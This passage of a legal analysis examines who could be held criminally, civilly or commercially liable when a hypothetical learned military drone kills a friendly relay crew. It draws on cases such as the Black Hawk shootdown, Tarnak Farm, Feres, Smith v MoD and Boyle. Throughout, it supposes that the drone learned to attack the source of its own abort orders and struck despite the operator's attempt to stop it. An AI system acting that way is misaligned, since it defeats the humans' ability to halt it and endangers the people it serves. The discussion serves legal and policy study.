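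Both sides of this debate have a point, partly because they use "responsible" in different ways. Sparrow asks whether it would be fair to blame or punish someone for a death. Kraska's accountability is closer to that of a naval captain whose ship runs aground while the captain is asleep. The captain may lose the command without having done anything a court would punish. An army can apply that standard to any weapon, but it would be a poor basis for imprisoning someone.

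#### Other places to look for the gap

More recently, Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that a strike is always the act of the person who used the weapon, even if it hits something that person did not intend. On this view, the battalion commander or the operator attacked the relay, not the drone. A bigger obstacle to prosecution than the machine's role seems to be the required state of mind, which the prosecutor must also prove and usually cannot when the case is about an accident.

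Gaeta thinks that programmers will usually escape liability for war crimes, because they tend to work in peacetime and without any link to a particular conflict. Marta Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers partly control how a weapon behaves after they have finished their work, so they could be liable if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta also suggests, as an idea that still needs to be explored, that Article 36 could be read as imposing a duty on the individuals who develop or acquire a weapon. They might then be criminally responsible for a serious failure to check whether it is legal. This reading would do little for the relay crew, since Article 36 is not usually read as covering danger to the side using the weapon.

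Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, attributes the accountability gap to how the laws of war treat honest mistakes. In one example, an automated gun guards a base at night, and villagers fleeing an attack approach with machetes and do not stop when warned. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile, the commander authorises fire and civilians die. In the other, no human takes part in the decision. The legal difficulty exists even with human sentries, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. Pacholska notes at least two cases in which adjudicators held that the rule includes a mental element, which would excuse some mistakes.

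*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) identifies several more weaknesses in the law that predate AI. Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition, and failing to take precautions before an attack is not in itself a crime. It is also unclear when a developer or procurement official would count as taking part in a war crime.

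If states filled all these gaps by agreeing to punish reckless attacks on civilians and careless target checks, the relay crew would gain only some indirect protection, because a manufacturer worried about civilian deaths might test its drones more carefully. The law of war crimes has never covered accidents among friendly troops, with or without AI. States have always left those accidents to their own military courts.

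### Offences under national military law

Military law punishes carelessness that would not be a crime in most civilian jobs, and it protects equipment as well as people. A US prosecutor would rely mainly on four offences in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which applies to American service members worldwide. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 contains fairly similar offences and also lets military courts try crimes under the ordinary law of England and Wales.

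| US offence | Minimum fault | Longest US sentence at that level of fault | Nearest British offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty | Neglect | 3 months, or 18 months if it causes death or grievous injury | Performing a duty negligently: 2 years |
| Negligent homicide | Ordinary carelessness | 3 years | No direct equivalent |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Culpable negligence, which includes disregard for foreseeable danger to others | 10 years | Gross negligence manslaughter: life |
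| Damage to military property | Neglect | 1 year if the damage exceeds $1,000 | Damaging service property negligently: 2 years |

To prove dereliction, a prosecutor must identify a specific duty and show that the accused knew of it or reasonably should have. The duty can come from a regulation, an order or custom. For an autonomous weapon, one source is Directive 3000.09, which requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the weapon's safety rules. Someone who properly tried to perform the duty but lacked the ability is not guilty.

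The property offence would apply even if no one had been at the relay. A US commander whose carelessness allowed a friendly drone to destroy a radio mast could in theory face a year in prison, even though the law of war crimes would not cover the incident.

Most cases never reach a court. A US commander can impose non-judicial punishment, which may include a reprimand, loss of pay or, for junior ranks, demotion. Service members can normally refuse it and demand a court martial, unless they are attached to a ship. British commanding officers hold summary hearings, and the accused can likewise choose a trial. Commanders may also reprimand officers administratively or relieve them of command without proving an offence. During the 1991 Gulf War, Lieutenant Colonel Ralph Hayles, who commanded a US Army Apache helicopter battalion, fired on two American vehicles and killed two soldiers. The Army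 relieved him of command but did not court-martial him.

Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors, rather than commanders, have decided whether to charge manslaughter in the US forces. Commanders still usually decide whether to charge dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, the charges most likely to fit a drone accident. Those commanders' own decisions about training or equipment may have contributed to the accident.

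### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The dead included American, British, French, Turkish and Kurdish passengers. The pilots flew past to identify the helicopters visually but mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks were sending an identification code meant for use outside the zone, because nobody had told their crews to change it on entry. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighter pilots.

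The Air Force charged one of the F-15 pilots, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, with 26 counts of negligent homicide and with dereliction of duty. It charged five officers from the AWACS with dereliction. After preliminary hearings, it dropped the charges against May and four of the AWACS officers. The other F-15 pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, had testified under immunity. Only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the AWACS controllers, stood trial, and a court-martial acquitted him in June 1995.

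The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, then reviewed the case and found that some officers' performance reports did not reflect their failures. He barred both F-15 pilots and several of the AWACS crew from flying duties for at least three years, so the heaviest consequences were administrative.

Wang's defenders argued that he was a scapegoat for a much larger failure. The acquittal does not prove this, but it shows how hard it is to convict one person when many people have each made a small mistake. The passengers might have lived if anyone had set the right code, warned the pilots or looked more closely at the helicopters. The relay-station case is similar, with the added problem that some of the mistakes were made years earlier in a company's offices.

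### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar, Afghanistan. It came from Canadian soldiers training with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp. Schmidt asked for permission to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to hold fire. Moments later Schmidt declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb. It killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

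The Air Force charged Schmidt and his flight leader, Major William Umbach, with involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty, unusually serious charges for a mistake in a combat zone. The defence argued that nobody had told the pilots about the exercise and that the amphetamines the Air Force issued to keep pilots awake might have impaired their judgement.

In 2003 the Air Force dropped the manslaughter and assault charges. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. Schmidt turned down non-judicial punishment and asked for a court-martial, but changed his mind the following year. In July 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672 in pay.

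Schmidt had received a clear instruction to wait, and the recording of his radio conversation showed that he did not. This made dereliction much easier to establish than in the Black Hawk case, where investigators had to work out which of several controllers should have spoken up. Unlike Schmidt, the operator in the relay-station case tried to stop the attack.

A British case held people further up the chain of planning responsible. In 2012, machine-gun fire killed Ranger Michael Maguire in what should have been a safe area during an exercise at Castlemartin in Wales. In 2018, a court martial convicted the captain who had planned the exercise of manslaughter, and two others, including a lieutenant colonel, of negligently performing a duty. None of the three had fired the gun. Courts expect far more caution on a peacetime training range than in battle, but the case shows that military law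 can punish an officer for decisions about where weapons are pointed and where people stand. The battalion commander made much the same decisions about the ridge.

### What a commander would have to know

A negligence case against the battalion commander would depend on what a reasonably careful commander would have foreseen. Nobody in the battalion knew that the drone attacked things that interrupted it, so the defence would probably argue that the attack was unforeseeable. A prosecutor could answer that the commander did not need to foresee the exact cause, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A commander who sends a weapon to hunt radars near a friendly mast covered in antennas can reasonably foresee that it may mistake the mast for a radar. Leaving the ridge unmarked could therefore be negligent even though misidentification did not cause this attack.

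The prosecutor would still have to prove that the omission caused the deaths. If an engineer replayed the attack in a simulator with the ridge marked and the drone still attacked, the negligent homicide charge would probably fail. A charge of simple dereliction might survive because it does not require proof of harm, but the longer sentence for causing death would not be available.

The commander's position gets worse with each additional piece of information:

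- If the commander had only the manual and the official approval, relying on them would probably be reasonable, and a conviction for homicide would be unlikely.
- If the approval stated that every trial had used a direct radio link, using a relay without asking for advice would look careless.
- If another unit had reported a drone turning towards its relay, launching near a staffed relay without precautions could amount to culpable negligence, and therefore manslaughter.

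General knowledge about AI is harder to place on this scale. By 2026 an officer could easily have read that learned systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, but that alone would not tell the officer which goal a particular drone had learned or what precautions to take. If a court treated such knowledge as enough, nearly every use of a learned weapon would be negligent. Miller's duty to seek information suggests a sensible middle course: commanders must at least ask how the trials differed from where they plan to fight. Asking would have taken the battalion commander a few minutes, and an honest answer would have included the direct link.

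*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes settling much of the question of responsibility before an operation, through an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would first work with a system in simulations, exercises and trials, slowed down or sped up so that people could follow its decisions. They would then set out in writing what the system may do and accept responsibility for it. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, does not offer a finished legal instrument and leaves open whether such systems are predictable enough.

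A document of this kind would make prosecutions easier because it would record what the commander knew. It could also protect a careful commander, who could show which tests the engineers had run and what they had promised. But officers might sign for the system's behaviour when they could not realistically check it.

### Whether the law reaches the people who bought the weapon

The programme office and its superiors had more power than the battalion commander to prevent the deaths, but they are harder to prosecute under military law. Many procurement officials are civilians, and the US military code covers civilians only in limited circumstances, mainly when they accompany forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation. A civilian who wrote the drone's performance requirement could be fired for it but would not normally face a court martial.

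Uniformed officials are subject to the code, but time limits may protect them. For most offences, including dereliction, prosecutors must bring charges within five years, and the usual limit for non-judicial punishment is two years. If an officer approved a poor test plan four years before the drone entered service, and the drone killed the relay crew a year after that, the five years would end just as investigators started work. For a homicide charge, the limitation period would probably start only at the deaths, but the prosecutor would have to trace them back through the company's training, the trials, the legal review, the officials who signed the approval and the battalion's decisions.

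English law creates another obstacle because not knowing about a risk can protect the accused from conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution must show that a serious and obvious risk of death was reasonably foreseeable. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that later killed him. The court held that foreseeability depends on what the accused knew at the time, not on what a proper examination would have revealed. By the same reasoning, an official who never ordered a test with a relay within reach could argue that, without the results, the risk was not obvious. That defence would be much weaker for an official who ordered the test and ignored a bad result.

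Britain can also prosecute organisations under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. The Act applies to the Ministry of Defence but exempts military operations, preparation for them, and hazardous training.

The closest British precedent for holding procurement and safety officials to account concerns the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that a safety assessment of the aircraft had missed serious dangers that a careful one would have caught. The review criticised ten people by name, including senior officers and employees of BAE Systems and QinetiQ, but prosecutors charged none of them.

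In response to the review, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made named officers, known as duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life from the aircraft under their control. This does not guarantee that anyone will look for goal misbehaviour, but an investigator will know whom to ask. In the relay-station case, a prosecutor would first have to establish who was responsible for ordering a test with a friendly relay within the drone's reach, and might well find that nobody had been given that responsibility.

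## Claims by soldiers, families and allies against the state

Even if no official is charged, the dead soldiers' families might try to sue the state that fielded the drone. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, and it can order a government to pay damages and hand over documents. The families' chances of getting that far depend mostly on the country. American law blocks nearly all such claims at the start, while British law allows some. Australia has a criminal workplace safety law that binds its defence department. The allied soldier's family faces a further obstacle, because allied governments often agree in advance to give up claims against each other.

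### Why American families cannot sue

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. The Act does not exclude soldiers, but the US Supreme Court unanimously held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from "activity incident to service". The ruling covered three cases. Feres had died in a fire in a barracks with an allegedly defective heating plant, an army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel inside another soldier, and a third soldier had died after allegedly careless medical treatment.

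The Court gave three main reasons. The Act makes the government liable only where a private person would be, and no private person commands an army. The Act also applies the law of the place where the negligence occurred, and the Court thought it made no sense for a soldier's rights to depend on where the army had posted him. Finally, Congress had already provided benefits for dead and injured soldiers, without saying how to combine them with damages. One of the widows stood to receive more than $22,000 in benefits, but could have won at most $15,000 under Illinois law.

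Later decisions added the reason that lawsuits would weaken discipline by having judges second-guess orders. *The Feres Doctrine, Part I* (2025) points out that the Court's policy reasons appear nowhere in the Act. The Court conceded that its reading was open to challenge and noted that Congress could correct any mistake.

If the relay-station ministry were American, *Feres* would end the families' case almost immediately, because the crew were on duty and the alleged negligence was the government's. It would not matter that the programme office had planned the inadequate trials years earlier and far from any fighting.

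#### The exceptions behind *Feres*

Overturning *Feres* would not be enough, because the Act contains exceptions that would probably defeat the claim anyway.

One exception bars claims arising out of the military's combatant activities in time of war. It would very likely apply here because the drone was attacking enemy radars. The exception doesn't require Congress to have declared war. In 1992 a federal appeals court applied it to claims over the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Another exception bars claims for injuries in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that it applies even when the government made its mistake in the United States.

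The discretionary-function exception protects decisions that involve a policy choice. A court first asks whether a rule left the official any choice and, if it did, whether that kind of choice involves weighing policy aims, such as safety against cost or speed. Directive 3000.09 requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" but leaves testers to decide how to do it. The government would argue that choosing which tests to pay for is the sort of judgement the exception protects. If the directive instead required testers to place a friendly relay within reach of every armed drone, an official who skipped that test would have had no discretion, and this exception would not apply. A vague testing rule is therefore easy for the state to satisfy and also makes it hard to sue over inadequate testing.

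#### What the families receive

The families would receive benefits without having to prove fault. The next of kin of an American soldier who dies on duty get $100,000, plus up to $500,000 from life insurance for which soldiers pay premiums. A surviving spouse also receives a pension of roughly $1,700 a month. These sums are the same whether an enemy shell, a road accident or the army's own drone killed the soldier, and regardless of the programme office's conduct.

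#### Attempts to narrow the rule

The Supreme Court turned down two chances to reconsider *Feres* in 2025. In February it declined to hear *Carter v. United States*, a malpractice case. Thomas (2025) dissented, calling the rule an "atextual" exception. In November it declined to hear *Beck v. United States*, which concerned Cameron Beck, an airman who died when a government employee's car hit his motorcycle. Sotomayor and Thomas (2025) both criticised *Feres* in that case, and Sotomayor called it "a difficult decision to justify". Only Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to hear the case, which needed four votes. Sotomayor voted against hearing it out of respect for precedent and asked Congress to act, according to *Access to Justice* by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief supporting the Becks.

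A win for the Becks might not have helped the relay crew's families. One question in the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Beck v. United States*, was whether *Feres* applies only when military duties or orders directly caused the injury. Beck was riding home for lunch, while the relay crew were on the ridge under orders.

Congress has made one exception. Since late 2019, service members have been able to claim compensation for malpractice at military hospitals, but the Defense Department decides the claims and they cannot take the department to court. *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault* (Kime, 2026) describes a bill that would create a similar route for victims of sexual assault. Neither measure deals with weapons. *Feres* also has defenders. *Statement of Paul F. Figley* (Figley, 2019) urged a House subcommittee to leave it alone.

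Families would have a better chance suing the contractor than the state. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed a wounded soldier's negligence suit against a contractor to go ahead (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### The British tank case

British soldiers can sue the Ministry of Defence, and the leading case on how far that right extends into war arose from a friendly fire incident. Just after midnight on 25 March 2003, outside Basra, the commander of a British Challenger II tank saw hot spots through his thermal sights and thought they might be men at a bunker. They were men on top of another Challenger, but he had lost his bearings and did not know that other British tanks were in the area. With permission, he fired two shells, which killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and injured two others.

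Allbutt's widow and the two survivors blamed the ministry rather than the crew that fired. They alleged that the ministry should have fitted the tanks with devices that identify friendly vehicles and with equipment that shows a crew where it is and which way it is looking, and that it should have trained crews better to recognise friendly tanks. Their case reached the Supreme Court together with claims by the families of two soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers.

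In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court had to decide only whether the claims could go to trial. It allowed all of them to proceed, by four votes to three. Lord Hope wrote for the majority, joined by Lady Hale, Lord Walker and Lord Kerr, while Lords Mance, Wilson and Carnwath dissented, according to Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules*.

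#### Combat immunity

Combat immunity means that the armed forces owe no duty of care during active operations against an enemy. It comes from a 1940 Australian case about a warship's collision with a civilian vessel. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal relied on it to reject a claim by a soldier injured by his own gun team while firing into Iraq. The Ministry of Defence wanted the immunity to cover anything that led to a death in combat, including equipment it had bought and training it had given years before.

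Lord Hope refused to extend combat immunity to decisions about equipment and training. When officials make these decisions, he wrote, "there is time to think things through", and it is reasonable to expect them to take care. He also expected claimants to find it easier to prove a breach if the failure occurred before deployment. Officials can ask for a test, read the result and change the order, while a commander under fire has little time and must use whatever equipment and orders others have supplied.

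This reasoning suits a weapon whose behaviour is learned in training. The tank commander chose his target in the middle of a battle, but the relay-station drone's training had determined what it would attack before the army took delivery. The families could therefore follow the Challenger claimants' approach and sue over the trials rather than the battalion's conduct. Their complaint would be more modest in one respect, since a few days in a simulator cost far less than fitting a whole tank fleet with new devices. If the army had retrained the drone at the front between missions, the ministry could argue more strongly that the retraining was part of active operations.

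#### The right to life

The Land Rover families also relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. All seven judges agreed that British soldiers in Iraq were within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction under the Convention. Article 2 requires a state to have systems that protect life, which can include training soldiers and buying equipment. It can also require the state to take practical steps against a real and immediate risk to life.

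Lord Hope largely ruled out claims over decisions made at a high level and closely tied to politics, and over those made in direct contact with the enemy. He left courts to judge claims over decisions between these extremes case by case. He warned the families that it was "far from clear" they would win.

The drone's test plan would probably fall in that middle ground, because whether to simulate a relay is a technical question that no minister needs to settle. The families would still have to show that the state's rules or controls were inadequate. In a 2010 case about a Bulgarian soldier killed in parachute training, the European Court of Human Rights said that such failures breach Article 2, but that one person's carelessness or a coincidence of unfortunate events does not. The ministry would describe the relay deaths as such a coincidence. The families could reply that nobody had the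 job of passing on what the company knew about the jammers, which is a fault in the controls.

#### The dissent

Lord Mance thought a court could not separate procurement decisions from conduct in battle. According to the claimants' court papers, a major had learned of the other tanks' position about 12 hours before the shooting and told nobody. If the ministry argued that this failure was the real cause, a judge would have to examine the conduct of officers in the field, even though the claimants had carefully avoided criticising them. Lord Mance also considered defence purchases political, because they involve guesses about future wars and hard choices about money, often with secret information. He thought ministers should answer for them in Parliament.

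In the relay-station case, the ministry would certainly raise the first objection by pointing to the commander who left the ridge unmarked. But a replay of the flight with the ridge marked might show that the omission made no difference, and the court would then not need to judge the commander's conduct. The second objection is stronger against a claim that the army should have bought better vehicles than against a claim that it should have tested the drone it bought.

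#### After the judgment

The ministry settled the Land Rover claims, so the courts never decided whether it had been negligent. In August 2017 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, apologised to the families for delays in replacing the vehicles. The tank claims also appear never to have reached a trial judgment.

The government has tried to limit such cases. In December 2016 the ministry proposed to write a broader combat immunity into law and, in return, to pay people injured or bereaved in combat as much as a court would have awarded, without proof of fault. This would have been generous to many families, but they would have lost the chance for a judge to examine what went wrong. The plan did not become law. The Overseas Operations Act 2021 was narrower. It stopped courts from allowing injury claims over operations abroad more than six years after the injury or, if later, after the claimant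 learned the key facts. The date of knowledge could matter greatly for a weapon that uses machine learning, because investigators may at first attribute deaths to misidentification.

Until 1987, soldiers generally could not sue the Crown for injuries caused by their colleagues. The law that ended this immunity lets ministers revive it, including for warlike operations abroad, but no government had done so by 2013.

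### Australian safety law

Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 treats the Department of Defence as an employer and soldiers as its workers. The department must protect them as far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is a crime if it exposes them to a risk of death or serious injury, even if no one dies. The regulator, Comcare, investigates and sends its evidence to federal prosecutors.

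The fullest example is a friendly-fire death. On 10 May 2017, Private Jason Challis was taking part in a live-fire exercise in a mock village of plywood buildings. After a pause, he stayed behind the rear wall of one building, out of sight. His team had 65 seconds before the exercise restarted but did not notice he was missing. They fired at a target on the other side of the wall and killed him.

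The department pleaded guilty, and its admissions are set out in the Northern Territory Local Court's *Comcare v Commonwealth of Australia (Department of Defence)* (2021). Army rules already required a risk assessment, markings on dangerous areas and rehearsals without live ammunition, but the officers had done none of these things for Challis's section. The department's offence was having no mechanism, such as a checklist, to make sure officers followed the rules. It was fined A$1 million out of a possible A$1.5 million, according to The New Daily's *Defence fined $1m over soldier’s death* (2021). The army has since added a checklist and regular audits.

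Two of the sentencing principles the judge cited would also help a prosecutor in the relay-station case. An offence is more serious if the risk of injury was foreseeable, even if nobody could have foreseen the precise cause of the injury. It is also more serious if the offender neglected a simple, well-known precaution. The department could have foreseen that an armed drone might hit friendly troops, although it could hardly have predicted that its drone would attack a relay on a ridge.

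#### Whether equipment has led to a prosecution

There appears to have been no conviction over the design or purchase of military equipment. The closest case is probably a A$350,000 fine imposed after an eight-tonne device for stopping aircraft fell from a truck and severed an airman's leg. Comcare's *Defence fined over safety failures at RAAF base* (2021) shows that the fault lay in how workers had secured the device. Safety Solutions' *Defence fined over soldier's death in training exercise* (2015) reports that, in an earlier case, the department paid A$220,000, close to the maximum at the time, over another soldier shot dead in training. Prosecutors also brought a charge in 2023 over an army recovery vehicle that had rolled over and killed two soldiers (Comcare, *Defence charged over double road fatality*, 2023).

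A helicopter crash has come closest to testing the law on equipment. On 28 July 2023 an army MRH-90 Taipan flew into the sea off Queensland during a night exercise, killing all four aboard. Comcare (2026) concluded that the department had known of risks from tired crews and from TopOwl, the pilots' helmet-mounted display, and had not taken the available precautions. Comcare sent prosecutors a file of evidence on each risk. In July 2025 the prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no reasonable prospect of a conviction.

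The military's inspector-general published a three-year inquiry into the crash on 30 November 2026. The main cause was that the pilots lost their sense of which way was up. Poor visibility, fatigue and known equipment deficiencies contributed. The army's own testers had judged the helmet display a safety risk, but nobody investigated further, partly because of tensions between the testers and the aviation chain of command (The Queenslander's *String of tragic flaws led to fatal helicopter crash* (2026)). The chief of the defence force has accepted almost all the recommendations (Australian Aviation's *Defence chief accepts recommendations from Taipan enquiry* (2026)).

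A prosecution over the Taipan crash is still possible. The usual two-year limit has passed, but Comcare believes the inquiry's findings may extend it by 12 months, and its chief executive told senators in June that prosecutors should bring a case (Shepparton News' *Defence might have broken the law in fatal Taipan crash*). Even so, the 2025 refusal to prosecute is discouraging for the relay crew's families. Testers in the Taipan case had found and recorded a danger, but nobody ran the test in the relay-station case, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the department should have run it.

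The Act also has limits in war. It does not require anything that would harm Australia's defence, and the chief of the defence force can exempt particular activities. The known convictions concern training and work on bases. One part of the government pays the fines to another, and the families receive none of the money.

### Claims between allies

If both states belong to NATO, the allied soldier's government has probably already given up its claim against the other state. Otherwise, it may be better placed than a family to pursue one, because it can deal with the other state as an equal.

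Under Article VIII(4) of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, a 1951 treaty on troops stationed in one another's countries, each member waives its claims against the others for the death or injury of its service members on official duty. Paragraph 1 does much the same for damage to military property, provided there is a link to NATO activity. So if one member's autonomous system destroyed an ally's military equipment during such activity, the ally's government probably could not claim for it. Both waivers apply however careless the other side was.

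Civilians fare much better under paragraph 5, which has the host country pay people harmed by a visiting force's official acts. The visiting country normally refunds 75% if it alone was responsible. In 1998 a US Marine Corps jet cut the cable of an Italian ski lift and killed 20 people. Italy paid about $1.9 million for each victim, and the United States reimbursed three-quarters of that.

The agreement mainly covers forces in members' own territory. Allies fighting elsewhere usually make separate arrangements, often with similar waivers. Kuwait is not a NATO member, so the agreement would not determine who pays for the three American F-15Es lost there.

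An ally that has not waived its claim could rely on the general law of state responsibility. An army's acts count as its state's acts, even when a machine carried them out, and a state that breaks an international obligation must make full reparation. The ally would have difficulty identifying which obligation was broken, because it had agreed to its soldier's deployment and no settled rule forbids hitting an ally's troops by accident. A government that has waived its claim cannot revive it under this law.

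The waivers in Article VIII cover claims by governments, not families, so the soldier's relatives could still try to sue. In the United States they would probably lose. An appeals court applied *Feres* to a West German officer's death in 1978. In 1992, two missiles from the American aircraft carrier Saratoga hit the Turkish destroyer Muavenet during an exercise and killed five of its crew. Another court dismissed a suit by Muavenet sailors in 1997 as a political question. A British court would be more open to the relatives' claim, unless combat immunity applied.

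Governments sometimes pay anyway. The United States gave Turkey a frigate to replace the Muavenet. After American fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the United States offered $100,000 to the family of each of the 11 foreigners killed, as a humanitarian gesture. The families of the Americans killed got only their normal benefits, and members of Congress introduced a bill to pay them the same amount. In the relay-station case, too, the allied soldier's family might receive a payment that the other two families could not get.

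### What each state pays and discloses

| System | What the state pays | What it has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fixed benefits; no damages for negligence in service | The legal investigation, with secret and private material removed; usually nothing more through a lawsuit, because courts dismiss it early |
| United Kingdom | No-fault compensation, plus damages if a claim succeeds or settles | Evidence at an inquest; relevant documents if a lawsuit goes far enough, though judges can hear secret evidence in private |
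| Australia | Military compensation; fines that go to the treasury | The facts behind a conviction; evidence at any public inquiry |
| Between NATO allies | Usually nothing by right; sometimes a voluntary payment | Whatever the governments agree to share |

A state can compensate a family while disclosing very little about what went wrong. By settling the Land Rover claims, the British ministry avoided a trial at which its officials would have had to explain their decisions. In the Challis case, the family received none of the fine, but the court published a detailed list of the department's failures. The Taipan inquiry went further, holding nine rounds of public hearings with transcripts, according to the inspector-general's office (IGADF). But the families who read its draft report faced legal penalties if they shared it.

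## Claims against the manufacturer

American families barred by *Feres* from suing the government can still sue the company that made the weapon. A private company has no sovereign immunity, and waivers between allied governments do not protect it, so the allied soldier's relatives could sue too. In the relay-station case, the company also chose how to score the drone and knew that it attacked jammers. But US courts have given military suppliers a separate defence, and for decades some courts also rejected nearly any claim that arose from combat. In April 2026 the Supreme Court sharply narrowed this broader protection.

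### The government contractor defence

On 27 April 1983 a US Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during training. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, which made the helicopter, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the water pressure. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

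- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

Justice Scalia based this defence on the discretionary-function exception, which protects officials' policy choices from lawsuits. If nobody can sue the government for choosing a certain hatch, a jury should not make the company pay for building it as ordered. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature. The third removes a reason to hide risks. Without it, a company might lose the contract by disclosing them and would face no liability for keeping quiet.

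Scalia gave two examples of cases the defence does not cover. If the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the maker, the maker can still be liable for omitting a safety feature, because it could have included the feature and still met the order. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and that model happens to have outward-opening hatches, the government has no particular interest in the hatches, so the maker gets no protection.

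### Whether anyone approved the drone's goal

The programme office bought the relay-station drone much as one might buy an air conditioner, specifying results and leaving the drone's behaviour to the company. The families would argue that no official ever considered whether the drone should attack the source of its own abort orders.

The company has a serious argument that the army approved a precise design. It ended all training before delivery, so the army tested and accepted one fixed network, and the file containing that network is as precise as any blueprint. *Boyle* does not require officials to draw up the design themselves. The Court also rejected a stricter test, under which a company that took a real part in the design would have had to warn of its risks and point out the alternatives it knew of. Suppliers have also won cases about how a machine performs in bad conditions. Mondaq's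 *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes how the contractor defence defeated claims against the makers of a Marine Corps Osprey that crashed after it sucked in sand while landing and its engine stalled.

The families probably have the better argument, because precise specifications matter only as a sign that somebody considered the feature. An official can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but nobody can see from a network's parameters that it will attack a relay. Accepting the network is closer to ordering a helicopter by model number than to approving its design. Justice Brennan complained in dissent that approval might mean "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp from a federal procurement officer". A court would confirm that fear if it treated acceptance trials as approval of everything a network might do.

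The company would have a much stronger defence if the programme office had read the scoring formula and accepted it, knowing that it assigned no value to friendly equipment, because that would look like a policy choice. A reward audit could therefore help the company in court if officials saw a bad result and fielded the drone anyway.

The second condition, conformity, depends on what the contract included. The drone destroyed the required share of radars, but its manual described attacks only on radars. If the contract incorporated the manual, a drone that attacked a relay did not conform.

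*Boyle* concerned design defects. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that courts have disagreed about whether the defence also covers manufacturing defects, such as a badly welded joint. With a learned system, it is unclear where design ends and manufacture begins. The goal a network learns can depend on its random starting settings, so the same scoring formula and simulator might produce a safe drone on one run and a dangerous one on the next. If the formula and simulator are the design, a bad training run looks more like faulty manufacture, and the company might lose the defence.

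The third condition requires a supplier to warn only about dangers it knows of. The company told the programme office nothing about the jammers, but it might say that it considered attacking them a useful skill and never realised that the drone might treat a friendly relay the same way. Brennan objected that the defence would cover even a blatant defect if the company had missed it. On that reading, a company that never tested its drone near a relay would have nothing to disclose. A jury would normally decide what the engineers knew.

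### Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons shows what can happen when a supplier voices doubts about a use of its product and tries to restrict it. The company, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

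Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept an "all lawful uses" term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

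Anthropic went to two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

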